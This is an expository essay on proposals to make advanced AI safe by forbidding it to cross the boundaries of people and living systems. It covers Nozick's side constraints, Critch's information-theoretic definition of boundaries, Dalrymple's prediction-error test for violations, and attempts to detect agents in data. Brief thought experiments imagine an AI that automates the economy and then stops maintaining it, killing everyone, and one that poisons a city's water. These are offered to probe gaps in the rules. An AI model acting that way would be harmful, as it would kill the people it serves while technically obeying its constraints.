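# Respect for boundaries and non-interference as safety principles for advanced AI

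## What boundary rules for AI propose, and where the idea comes from

Boundary rules are proposed safety rules that would forbid advanced AI to cross the boundaries of people, groups and other living systems without permission. A boundary, or membrane, is whatever keeps the inside of a living system roughly causally separate from its surroundings. Skin does this for a body, a firewall for a computer network, and a border for a country. Designers who adopted such a rule would specify the boundaries of agents, require the AI to stay outside them, and leave what happens inside to the agents, rather than try to teach the AI everything people care about.

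AI safety researchers took up the idea under the name "boundaries" in 2022. Political philosophers had already been debating very similar rules for decades.

### Why specifying human values is hard

The obvious way to make a powerful AI safe is to make it want what people want, which requires someone to state those wants in a form a machine can act on. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, discussed this problem in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft plan for building safe AI. People don't have a specification of their wants in their heads, and they are bad at checking a formal one that someone else has drafted, even if it is only a few hundred lines long. Designers could skip the specification and have the AI follow human judgement directly, but Dalrymple objects that people disagree with one another and with themselves, and judge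 the same case differently when it is described differently.

Adding up people's preferences also poses a mathematical problem. An agent with a preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function represents a consistent set of preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so that an agent facing uncertainty picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The standard axioms, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, don't fix these numbers completely. If *u* represents somebody's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Suppose a town can build either a park or a road. Ann's utility is 10 for the park and 0 for the road, and Ben's is 0 for the park and 6 for the road. The park wins by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, but the road then wins by 12 to 10. Anyone adding up human preferences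 has to decide how much each person's scale counts, and the preferences themselves don't determine that.

Preferences also change over time, and an AI with the task of satisfying them might find it easier to alter them.

One ambitious target is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Chris Lakin, who has gathered much of the work on boundaries, accepts this as the ideal in *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023) but argues that the first very capable systems can do without it. They need only the part of morality that keeps everyone safe while researchers work out the rest. A reader commenting on a later post of Lakin's, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, feared that hitting the ambitious target could itself be a disaster. Plenty of people have believed that heretics deserve eternal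 torment, and an AI carrying out the blended will of humanity might act on that belief. (The same reader doubted that boundaries would protect anyone from such an AI once it existed.)

A rule against crossing boundaries would avoid much of this work, since a neighbour can stay out of a house without knowing what its owner wants from life. In January 2023, Dalrymple named defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as his favourite aim for a first powerful AI. He considered it far less ambitious, and less idiosyncratic, than "human values". Lakin reproduces the remark in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023).

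Lakin acknowledges that an agent whose membrane stays intact is safe and keeps control over what lies inside, but that this thin standard doesn't ensure that its life goes well. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a short list of prohibitions would still be enough to make human survival highly probable.

### Nozick's line around the person

The philosophical model for such a rule is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which treats rights as side constraints, or limits on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to advance. If killing one innocent person would prevent five murders, an agent whose goal is to minimise murders would kill that person. An agent under a side constraint against murder would refuse, because the constraint applies to the agent's own acts and not to the total number of murders.

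The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick's rights are also negative, meaning that they rule out certain treatment of people but don't require anyone to provide them with anything. Such rights protect negative liberty, the absence of interference by others. For example, a woman has the negative liberty to leave town if nobody prevents her from leaving, even if she cannot pay the fare.

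The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022), an introduction from a Canadian free-market think tank, says that Nozick does argue for these rights, despite readers' frequent complaint that he simply assumes them. The argument comes only in his third chapter. A person may sensibly accept a painful treatment now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When one person suffers so that another may gain, no larger being does both. Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person for the sake of others.

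The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Nozick's argument skips steps. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, doesn't have to believe in any larger being, only that a smaller loss is better than a greater one, whoever bears it. Nozick therefore needs a further premise, that a loss can be offset only by a gain to the same person. He needs another premise to conclude that sacrificing someone is prohibited, because the lack of a reason to do it doesn't make it wrong.

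In his fourth chapter Nozick pictured the constraints as a line enclosing an area of moral space around each individual, and asked whether others may cross it if they pay compensation. The only state he could justify was what political theorists call the night-watchman state, which guards these lines by protecting life, liberty, property and contract, and does nothing more.

AI researchers have adopted Nozick's idea of a night watchman without always keeping his side constraint. In August 2022 Dalrymple sketched an AI whose utility function would track the worst boundary violation that any citizen suffers, along with any shortfall in that citizen's basic resources. Because this makes reducing violations a goal, the AI would have a reason to commit a small violation to prevent a large one, which Nozick's constraints forbid. Lakin, who reproduces the sketch, disagrees with setting an AI to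 minimise violations. Dalrymple's plan of December 2022 was closer to a side constraint, since the designers would score only the effects of the AI's own actions during an initial period while it built planetary-scale infrastructure.

### Critch's membranes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch came to boundaries through a gap in bargaining theory. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) does not mention Nozick. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem depend on a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Critch points out that this point is often not fixed, though theorists usually treat it as if it were. A negotiator who receives a threat may call the police instead of going home, so conduct during the talks changes what the parties get if the talks fail. The disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects the parties when they walk away. For many people,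 that protection is a home where others leave them alone.

From this Critch concluded that the theory of how agents settle conflicts needs the boundaries of living systems among its basic terms. He gave six examples:

- a cell membrane, which divides the cell's interior from what surrounds it;
- a person's skin, which does the same for the body;
- a fence around a family's yard, between the household and its neighbours;
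- a firewall, between a local computer network with its users and the rest of the internet;
- a lasting dissociation between two social groups, which keeps each apart from the other;
- a national border, between a state and other states or international waters.

Critch uses "boundary" to mean a physical or cognitive layer that marks a real division in the world and does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system inside it. He denies that it is "just an arbitrary constraint or social norm". He later defined boundaries mathematically, based on how much information crosses them.

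The list is more mixed than that description suggests. A cell membrane physically stops molecules, but a garden fence stops very little and mostly marks where the neighbours would be trespassing. Long stretches of national border have no physical barrier.

The underlying biology was not new either. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and a field of work on self-maintaining systems had long stressed the importance of boundaries. Critch agreed, and replied that the point had not reached economics and game theory. In the index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he plans to move from game theory through AI alignment to existential risk, and the opening essay already treats human extinction by AI as a question of whether certain boundaries hold. These include the boundaries of human bodies and minds, and those around the territories and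 computer networks on which civilisation depends.

Dalrymple used the idea five months later in the plan of December 2022, where he hoped that boundaries would define safety conditions that a computer could check mathematically before an AI acted. Critch, Dalrymple and about a dozen others met in February 2024 for a Conceptual Boundaries Workshop. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop that followed in April. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposed a superintelligent AI whose job would be to keep the peace among nations. Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) asked which moral verdicts very different civilisations would reach if each were trying to match the others' answer. In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026)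 proposed that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry an AI to enforce a minimal code, including respect for property rights.

### Boundaries before preferences

Critch's boldest claim is that boundaries are "more fundamental than preferences", by which he means a better starting point for working out how people and AI systems should live together. He argues that an outsider can often detect a boundary by measuring how information flows, whereas preferences can only be inferred from behaviour.

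*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) uses the example of a bacterium, whose membrane lets in sources of energy and keeps out toxins. To satisfy the bacterium's preferences, someone would have to establish that it has some and then find out what they are. Lakin suggests that respecting its boundary probably only means leaving the membrane undisturbed. A biologist can see where the membrane is and whether it has burst without any view of what the bacterium wants. If people are similar in this respect, an AI could leave a person's boundary intact without knowing that person's aims. It could do the same for creatures whose minds it did not understand at all.

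Even for a cell, though, it is hard to say what counts as a violation. A commenter on the same post points out that viruses generally do not break through the membrane; the cell lets them in. The cell also lets in nutrients, so anyone who counts infection as a violation and feeding as harmless needs a reason for the difference, and the membrane does not obviously provide one. A defender could reply that infection often destroys the cell's ability to maintain itself, which is observable. That reply does not rely on preferences, but it makes survival the standard of what is good for the cell.

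That standard is contentious when applied to people. In a comment on Lakin and Dalrymple's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a reader asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if the body's boundary rests on the continuation of life. So the bacterium example supports a narrower claim than Critch's. It may be possible to locate a boundary without knowing anyone's preferences, but deciding which crossings to prevent may require knowing a lot about them.

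### A common rule or a liberal one

Boundary rules appeal to their defenders because agents of any kind might be able to share them. Agents with different values may never agree on what the world should be like, but each has an inside to protect, and each might accept restraint towards the others in return for the same. Critch and his colleagues at the company Encultured AI wrote in 2022 that the principles for respecting boundaries are not unique to humans and are simple enough to carry over between species, in a passage that Lakin reproduces. Dalrymple's version would not even require the AI to value people for their own sake.

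The suspicion on the other side is that this is a liberal theory of persons and property in technical language, in which separate individuals each control a body and some possessions, and owe one another only restraint and whatever they have agreed to. Treating the fence on Critch's list as a boundary assumes that the yard belongs to the family. The reader who asked about euthanasia observed, in the same comment on Lakin and Dalrymple's dialogue, that the boundaries of property and of municipalities depend on culture, law and custom and "vary wildly", so somebody has to choose among them. The reader did not mean this as an attack, and thought that allowing for such choices would help builders fit their systems to boundaries that the law already protects.

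An exchange under Lakin's compilation supports the suspicion. A critic imagined an AI that automates the economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. In this scenario everyone dies, although the AI has crossed no boundary. The reply was that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but it adds contract to a theory that already covered bodies and yards, and the result is close to Nozick's list of life, liberty, property and contract. Forethought concedes that its watchman is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom, self-determination or privacy.

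Boundary rules for AI come from the liberal tradition, but they could still suit everyone. Whether they do depends on what "neutral" means, and three tests distinguish the possible meanings.

1. **Can an observer find boundaries without making value judgements?** Two people with opposed moral views and the same measurements should then draw the same lines. A rule can fail this test and still be fair to all: no measurement shows that cars belong on the left side of the road.

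2. **Would agents with any values accept the rule?** The hard cases are agents who care intensely about what goes on inside other people's boundaries, such as a missionary, and agents strong enough to expect that they would win without a rule.

3. **Does the rule favour no way of life?** A ban on cutting human skin refers to a line that anyone can find, yet it would end the customs of a people who mark adulthood with scars and cost their neighbours almost nothing. The same question arises for a hermit and a commune under a rule that protects each person's separate holdings.

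## Boundary: a measurable separation between inside and outside

Critch thinks membranes, fences and borders share a pattern of cause and effect, which he defines mathematically in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). If the definition works, a boundary can be found by measurement alone, and boundaries pass the first test of neutrality.

### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch begins with *W*, the complete state of the world at one moment. At each time step the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This kind of process is called a Markov chain. The past still matters, but only through the traces it has left in the current state. For example, a fire in 1900 can affect a street today because the houses it destroyed are still missing.

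He then divides *W* into four parts:

- *E*, the environment, is everything outside the system.
- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part of the boundary that the environment mainly controls. It serves as the system's perception.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part that the interior mainly controls. It serves as the system's action.
- *V*, the interior, is whatever lies behind the boundary. Critch calls it the viscera.

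For a person, the eye's light-sensitive cells would fall mostly in *P*, the muscles of the hands and tongue in *A*, and most of the brain in *V*. Together the four parts must include everything in the world exactly once, but they don't have to be separate regions of space.

With a perfect boundary, the environment can influence the interior only through *P*, and the interior can influence the environment only through *A*. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the example of shining a light at somebody. The light affects the brain only indirectly, by activating the eyes, which send signals to the brain.

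This kind of boundary is a version of a Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about networks of variables. A blanket around some variables is a set of other variables that screens them off from the rest. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. For example, if a prisoner learns about a war only from letters, his beliefs will be correlated with what the newspapers print, but somebody who has read all his letters can't guess those beliefs any better by reading the newspapers too.

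Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence enters through *P* and leaves through *A*, and approximate because real boundaries leak. The 2023 account's examples of leaks are airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves, which spread outward from the head. Living things work to keep such leaks small.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

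Critch measures leaks in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Conditional mutual information is the average reduction for somebody who already knows a third quantity. The newspapers and the prisoner's beliefs have some mutual information, but none conditional on the letters.

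Infiltration is information that gets from the environment into the system without passing through its perception:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here *I* stands for mutual information and the upright bar means "given". Suppose an observer knows the system's present interior, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict its next interior state and action. The formula measures how much that prediction improves when the observer also learns the state of the environment. *Agg* combines the results for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum.

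Exfiltration is the same measure in the outward direction:

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Exfiltration is positive when the interior affects the outside by some route other than the system's actions, *A*. Saying a thought aloud does not count, because the information leaves through *A*, but a machine that read the same thought from the person's brain would cause exfiltration.

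To illustrate the first formula, let *E* be a fair coin flipped at each step, independently of everything else. If the system only sees the coin, each result enters *P* at the next step and reaches the interior one step later. An observer who knows *V*, *A* and *P* therefore already knows everything that shapes the next interior state, and learning the latest flip adds nothing. Infiltration is 0 even if the coin eventually governs everything the system does, because its influence passes through perception.

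Now suppose that the next interior state copies the coin directly, with an error in 25% of cases. An observer who can't see the coin has to guess the next state at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. An observer who can see it will be right 75% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

H(0.25) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

Infiltration is therefore about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits per step. It would be 1 bit if the interior copied the coin perfectly, and 0 if the error rate were 50%, because the interior would then be independent of the coin.

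Critch leaves the choice of *Agg* open, but it can greatly change the result. If the coin gets through in only one of a thousand steps, the maximum is still 0.19 bits but the average is about 0.0002. A stabbing is a rare event in a long life, so it would barely affect the average.

Infiltration also doesn't measure whether the influence helped or harmed. If the coin decides whether a medicine enters the blood, infiltration is 0.19 bits, and it would be the same for a poison. This is a problem for the 2023 account, which defines boundary violations simply as infiltration across human Markov blankets. By that definition, a life-saving injection is a violation but a lie is not, because the victim hears it through the ears. One reader of the account similarly objected that knowing an attacker can get in only through the official entrance doesn't help much. To distinguish wrongs from other crossings,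 a designer needs a further criterion, such as consent or Dalrymple's proposed test based on prediction errors.

### A living system as a decision rule

Critch uses infiltration to define a living system as a part of the world that has distinct channels for perception and action, and a boundary that roughly separates its interior from everything else. The boundary and interior must together carry out a decision-making process that maintains these features and the process itself.

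He represents the process by a decision rule, a function that takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and returns probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The rule might describe a careful planner, or an animal that settles for whatever is good enough. It does not take *E* as an input, although how the world actually changes may depend on all four parts.

This is why a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If *V*, *A* and *P* are identical at two moments but the environment differs, the rule must give the same forecast for both. For that forecast to be exactly right both times, the true probabilities must also be the same, which means that the environment made no difference beyond what the system had already perceived. In the example of the leaking coin, the best possible rule forecasts even odds at every step, while the true odds are always 75 to 25 one way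 or the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the error measures that Critch suggests, gives the difference between a forecast and the true probabilities in bits. By that measure, the best rule is wrong by about 0.19 bits per step, which is exactly the infiltration.

The error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not whether the system chooses well. A reckless gambler can fit a rule as closely as a prudent investor, as long as the gambling doesn't destroy the gambler.

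If a rule keeps fitting a system over some period, infiltration during that period cannot have been large, and the system's own choices cannot have destroyed its ability to keep following the rule. Critch treats this as survival. He also describes a counterpart, a "situation rule" that predicts the environment and perceptions without using information about the interior. It works when exfiltration is low and the environment remains hospitable, so it effectively defines a niche.

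Critch stresses that living systems are common because those that choose to keep themselves going tend to last. But non-living things last too. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, which generally hold up for longer than an organism's. Critch's requirement that the system make decisions doesn't exclude rocks, because his mathematics puts almost no limits on what counts as a decision rule. The rule "stay much as you are" is a function of the rock's interior and surface, it predicts the rock well, and following it keeps the rock in existence. A designer who wants an AI to protect people but allow quarrying therefore has to specify this separately, by making a value judgement about which boundaries matter, not where they are.

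Critch's definition resembles two older theories. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe a situation by listing an agent's options, the environment's options, and the world that results from each pair. Critch describes his definition as much like a Cartesian frame that extends over time, with Garrabrant's "agent" split into boundary and interior. In Karl Friston's theory of active inference, a Markov blanket also surrounds each organism, but the organism minimises surprise. Critch thinks that many organisms settle for good enough rather than minimising anything, and that organisms persist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

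Garrabrant called *Part 3a* his favourite thing he had read on the forum LessWrong in a year, but objected to much of its detail. He doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive features, because the interior and the environment might share control of some features and have no control over others. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this yields a division, but not that the resulting categories are natural. Another commenter asked about a baby, who seems to have no boundary just before conception and a full one at age 10, 15 or 20. Infiltration is measured in degrees, so it can register gradual change, but it supplies no threshold at which a prohibition would start.

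### Moving things

Sam Eisenstat raised the most discussed technical objection, which Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published in November 2023 as *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. It concerns the usual way of constructing a Markov blanket, which starts from a network whose nodes are physical facts about small regions of space at particular times.

A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, which the modeller has to choose before knowing where an agent will move. If a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on where a shadow falls, a blanket that encloses both landing places will also enclose empty ground, and a blanket that encloses only one will sometimes miss the grasshopper. This objection applies to almost anything worth calling an agent, since agents generally respond to their surroundings.

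Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps does not help the modeller find its Markov blanket. A blanket is defined by probabilities, and once the modeller knows the values of all the nodes, no uncertainty remains and any set of nodes would qualify. The modeller could instead give the grasshopper its own node, which represents it wherever it goes, but that requires already having found the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

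The researcher John Wentworth replied that this refutes only "structural" blankets, which cut the network along its existing nodes. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent, even a complicated function of the physical facts. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a valid variable even though the skin keeps moving. Demski accepted the point and added a note that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption. He also observed that a person may know that skin temperature and surface lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

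Critch's definition seems to escape the objection for the same reason, since he obtains the boundary by applying a function to the state of the whole world, and the function can pick out different places in different states. But Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is, and Demski thought the more flexible blankets might lose their connection with cause and effect. An arrow from one physical event to another has a clear causal meaning, but there may be no such arrow between two complicated functions of the whole world's state. Critch needs causal direction to tell perception from action. One commenter suggested a high-level causal model in which each intervention corresponds to an intervention on the underlying physics. That might work, but somebody would have to choose the high-level variables.

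### The choice of histories

Infiltration also depends on assumptions that the simple formula does not show. Every probability in the formula comes from a distribution over possible histories of the world, and changing that distribution changes the infiltration value even when the physical mechanism stays the same.

If the interior still copies the coin directly with a 25% error rate, but the coin lands heads 99% of the time, an observer can predict the next interior state fairly well without looking at the coin. Infiltration falls from 0.19 bits to about 0.008. If the coin always lands heads, infiltration is zero, although the environment acts on the interior exactly as it did before. This is a serious gap for AI safety. An AI that was certain to poison a city's water would cause no infiltration by doing so, because an observer could already predict the poisoning.

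Boundaries are also too easy to find when the set of histories is too narrow. Suppose a computer simulation contains a single self-maintaining pattern that drifts across an otherwise empty screen. Almost any way of dividing that world will leak very little, because very little happens in it. The histories must include hazards such as collisions and scarce food before the real boundary stands out as the one that holds. Somebody then has to decide which hazards to include. An observer learns nothing from conditions that would reduce every pattern to noise, but leaving out all damaging conditions would be just as bad.

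The physical world may have a single correct distribution on which well-informed observers would converge, but nobody can write it down. A more practical approach is to start with the stable mechanisms that produce the histories and ask what would happen if someone changed them. Forcing the biased coin to land tails and watching the interior change would expose the leak. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the AI done nothing would reveal the poisoning of the city. This is an improvement, but it requires choosing a causal model instead of a distribution. Neither choice is a moral one in itself, but where an AI is supposed to prevent certain harms, leaving a hazard out of the model is in effect a decision not to protect against it.

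### A feature of the model or of the world

Philosophers raised a more general doubt about Friston's use of Markov blankets before Critch published his definition. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that writers on active inference confuse a model with the thing it models. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a property of a network that a scientist has drawn to make predictions. The paper calls this a "Pearl blanket". A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

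They argue that the success of Pearl blankets doesn't support Friston blankets. The mathematics alone can show which variables in a model are independent, but not where minds or organisms end. Conclusions about those boundaries require further assumptions about how the model corresponds to reality, and depend mostly on those assumptions.

Critch might reply that the charge does not apply to his definition, because his *W* is the world in full detail rather than a model, so a boundary in *W* would be part of the world itself. But nobody can observe *W*. An AI that applied his definition would have to use a finite set of variables chosen by it or its designers, and the boundaries it found would belong to that model. Critch claims only that boundaries have a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning", which is weaker than claiming that they exist independently of any model.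 Observers who share a model could certainly check one another's results, and that may be enough for a treaty or a safety standard.

Defenders of Markov blankets can also deny that extra assumptions are a weakness. A general theory of agents need not produce a single boundary for each agent, and scientists routinely add assumptions when they apply mathematics to real things such as planets and proteins. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment. This is a reasonable answer in philosophy of mind, but it is less satisfactory for someone designing a prohibition, who must know whether taking away somebody's notebook crosses a protected boundary.

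The fullest technical reply is Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They defend Friston's general approach but concede that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system, and that every momentary state of every microscopic element has one. The number of blankets grows very rapidly with the number of components. To choose among them, they add a principle of parsimony, under which the best division is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. They regard the resulting objects only as useful for prediction, not as metaphysically special. Simplicity is not a moral value, so their method could still pass the first test of neutrality. But it needs a principle that doesn't come from the blankets themselves, much as Bruineberg and colleagues had said.

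### Finding boundaries in data

These ideas can guide a machine only if it can find boundaries without a person pointing to them. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), was an influential early attempt to make this possible. It counts a system as an agent, roughly, if the system would change its behaviour when its actions came to have different effects. A driver would try to adapt if the steering wheel suddenly worked in reverse, but a boulder rolling down a hill would not adapt to any such change. The method therefore relies on experiments. It also addresses a slightly different question from Critch's, because it identifies agents among variables that somebody has already chosen.

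Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that limit, writing that discovering an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and extend it to agency in general. They argue that an observer must decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is using it for. Similarly, an engineer can draw the boundary of a software agent around a whole learning program, including its random number generator, or only around the last few layers of its neural network, and the best policy for the agent may differ between the two.

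In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that this would make agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of the system. It would, but disliking that consequence doesn't show that the view is false. Their better answer is to propose a test that requires an agent to at least be able to change how it transforms its inputs based on its own past activity, which excludes ordinary thermostats and fixed filters. An observer could measure this ability, but only after deciding which system to measure, and Kagan and colleagues admit that the line between a system and its environment is often fuzzy.

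Beck and Ramstead relied more than most on data to determine where a boundary lies. Their program takes measurements of many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change, so a boundary can move, but an element must become part of the boundary before it can pass from the object to the environment. They ran the program at least ten times on each problem and kept the run that scored best on a measure that rewards explaining the data and penalises needless complexity.

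The program tracked a flame along a burning fuse and registered when it went out. Critics had offered flames as a counterexample to Markov blankets because a flame's matter is constantly replaced. In some runs the program identified the burned stretch behind the flame as the object, but those runs scored worse. In a simulated cell it found five objects, but it treated the membrane as a new kind of object after the membrane grew rotating, whip-like arms. A system that protected boundaries on this basis would also need a rule for deciding when something that has changed is still the same object.

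The results for Newton's cradle are less reassuring. This is the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row, and a ball that swings into one end sends another flying out from the other. The program arrived at two common divisions:

| Division | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common | Whichever balls are moving | Balls at the instant of collision | Balls that are more or less still |
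| Less common | Moving ball on one side | Balls that are more or less still | Moving ball on the other side |

Both divisions match ways people see the toy, so neither is a mistake. But an AI told to stay away from the object's boundary could handle the still balls freely under one division and would have to leave them alone under the other.

If the data allow several boundaries, the user's purpose can decide between them. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) applies this idea to product design. It modifies Beck and Ramstead's program to look for a surface that both fits the data and does what the designer needs, such as holding liquid in the case of a cup. When the data are weak, the designer's requirements dominate the result, and when the data carry no information, the requirements determine it entirely. This is useful in product design, but in a safety rule it would let the makers'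 values influence which boundaries the AI finds. An AI with poor data about a village would tend to find whatever boundaries its makers had told it to look for.

Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) is the closest attempt to build what Critch's proposal needs. It describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled numbers recorded over time, which Zarncke tested on a simulation where simple controllers share an environment. The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a boundary that leaks less than a chosen amount. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts the variables in each group into inputs, outputs and interior.

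The program found agents in the simulation but soon merged those that interacted or drew on the same resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels that respond in the same way to the same sun. Zarncke considers both results reasonable because these systems aren't independent by a strict statistical standard. But such merging would defeat a rule meant to protect people. Married couples, trading partners and members of a congregation interact constantly, and an AI that treated each such group as one system would see nothing wrong when one member harmed another.

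Loosening the standard would keep more agents separate, but somebody would have to decide how much leakage to tolerate. Zarncke also reports that the program needs many samples and tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. Computation grows very fast as variables are added, and an unrecorded common cause can put a boundary in the wrong place. He says the method does not yet discover agents in real-world data.

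He also worries that agents may change while the program is still collecting data. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) makes some progress on a related problem. It uses Markov blankets to detect when the causal relationships in a set of measurements have changed, and tests the method on synthetic data and on monitoring records from computer systems. It does not study agents, covers only linear relationships and two or three distinct regimes, and has difficulty with transitions between regimes.

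Even with better algorithms, measuring infiltration would require data about the interior, and Zarncke notes that nobody can look inside human beings in the way his program requires. An AI that did so would be taking information out of people by a route other than their actions, which is exfiltration by Critch's definition.

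## Violation and consent: which crossings are wrongs

Infiltration has the same value whether a needle delivers medicine or poison, so a rule against boundary violations needs another way to identify the crossings that wrong somebody. Dalrymple proposed a criterion based on prediction errors. Critch suggested one based on whether the system inside had a chance to decide for itself, which is close to the ordinary meaning of consent.

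### Dalrymple's prediction-error test

Dalrymple gave his test in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin's post of January 2024. The test compares two models of the same person. The first is an abstract model that treats her as a bounded agent, as Critch's decision rules do. The second divides the world into the same parts but may use any causal connection, including those that bypass her senses. An act pierces her boundary if it makes the bounded model's predictions worse relative to those of the best unrestricted model.

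In symbols, let *G* be the gap between the two models' errors:

G(act) = error of the bounded model − error of the best unrestricted model

The act pierces the boundary if G(act) is greater than G(no act).

Suppose an odourless gas puts a woman to sleep at her desk at noon. A common measure of a model's error is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. The bounded model, which uses only what she can perceive, gave a 1% chance to her falling asleep in the next minute, so its error is about 6.6 bits. The unrestricted model, which takes the gas into account, gave 90%, so its error is about 0.15 bits and the gap is about 6.5 bits. Without the gas she would have stayed awake, as both models would have predicted, and the gap would have been close to zero. Releasing the gas therefore pierced her boundary.

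The test uses the difference in how well two models predict, so ordinary unpredictability doesn't count as a violation. If the woman faints for reasons entirely inside her own body, both models predict equally badly and the difference stays at zero. It also stays at zero if somebody shouts "fire" and she runs outside, because the shout reached her through her ears and the bounded model could use it too.

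Comparing with what would otherwise have happened also fixes a flaw in plain infiltration, which does not count a poisoning that everybody could foresee. But the test adds the bounded model, which describes how people typically behave within what Dalrymple calls "operating conditions", and somebody has to decide which conditions and which typical behaviour go into it.

### Seven cases

Dalrymple was answering a commenter who had asked what "piercing" a membrane means and had listed seven cases. He gave a verdict on each.

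| Case | Is it a violation? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech takes the usual route through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching her body | Almost surely not | Separate positive goals would have to secure food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
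| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | People can typically walk to nearby streets, and she no longer can |
| Giving someone food that she would have bought anyway | Probably not | She keeps the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement she has just seen | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that the person making it did not corrupt |
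| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works like ordinary human influence |

Speech can become a violation if it damages the listener or exceeds the listener's operating conditions. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, so an extremely loud noise could pierce a boundary as a blow does.

The verdict on food is the hardest to accept. A reader of Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) made the same point with two other examples. Someone can starve a neighbourhood by emptying all the local supermarkets, or kill everyone by blocking out the sun, without doing anything to anybody's boundary. Lakin agreed that respect for boundaries is not enough for safety, but reserved judgement on the examples.

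It is also hard to reconcile the verdict that destroying someone's food is not a violation with the verdict that sealing a woman's house in concrete is one. Both acts remove something the victim relies on without touching her body. The woman in the sealed house can see the concrete, so a bounded model that included her perceptions would soon predict that she stays indoors, just as it would predict that a person without food grows weak and dies. Sealing the house counts as a violation only because Dalrymple's abstract model includes a regularity about where people can walk. If it also included the regularity that people can usually get a meal, destroying the food would count too, and the physics of the situation does not determine which regularities to include.

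Another participant in the thread, who was more open about this, argued that destroying food violates a boundary if boundaries extend as far as property, and that the concrete case depends on how much of the law boundaries include. This participant did not want to treat piercing as a "necessarily objective phenomenon". The original commenter objected that property would not help most people in the food case, because a farmer owns their food sources.

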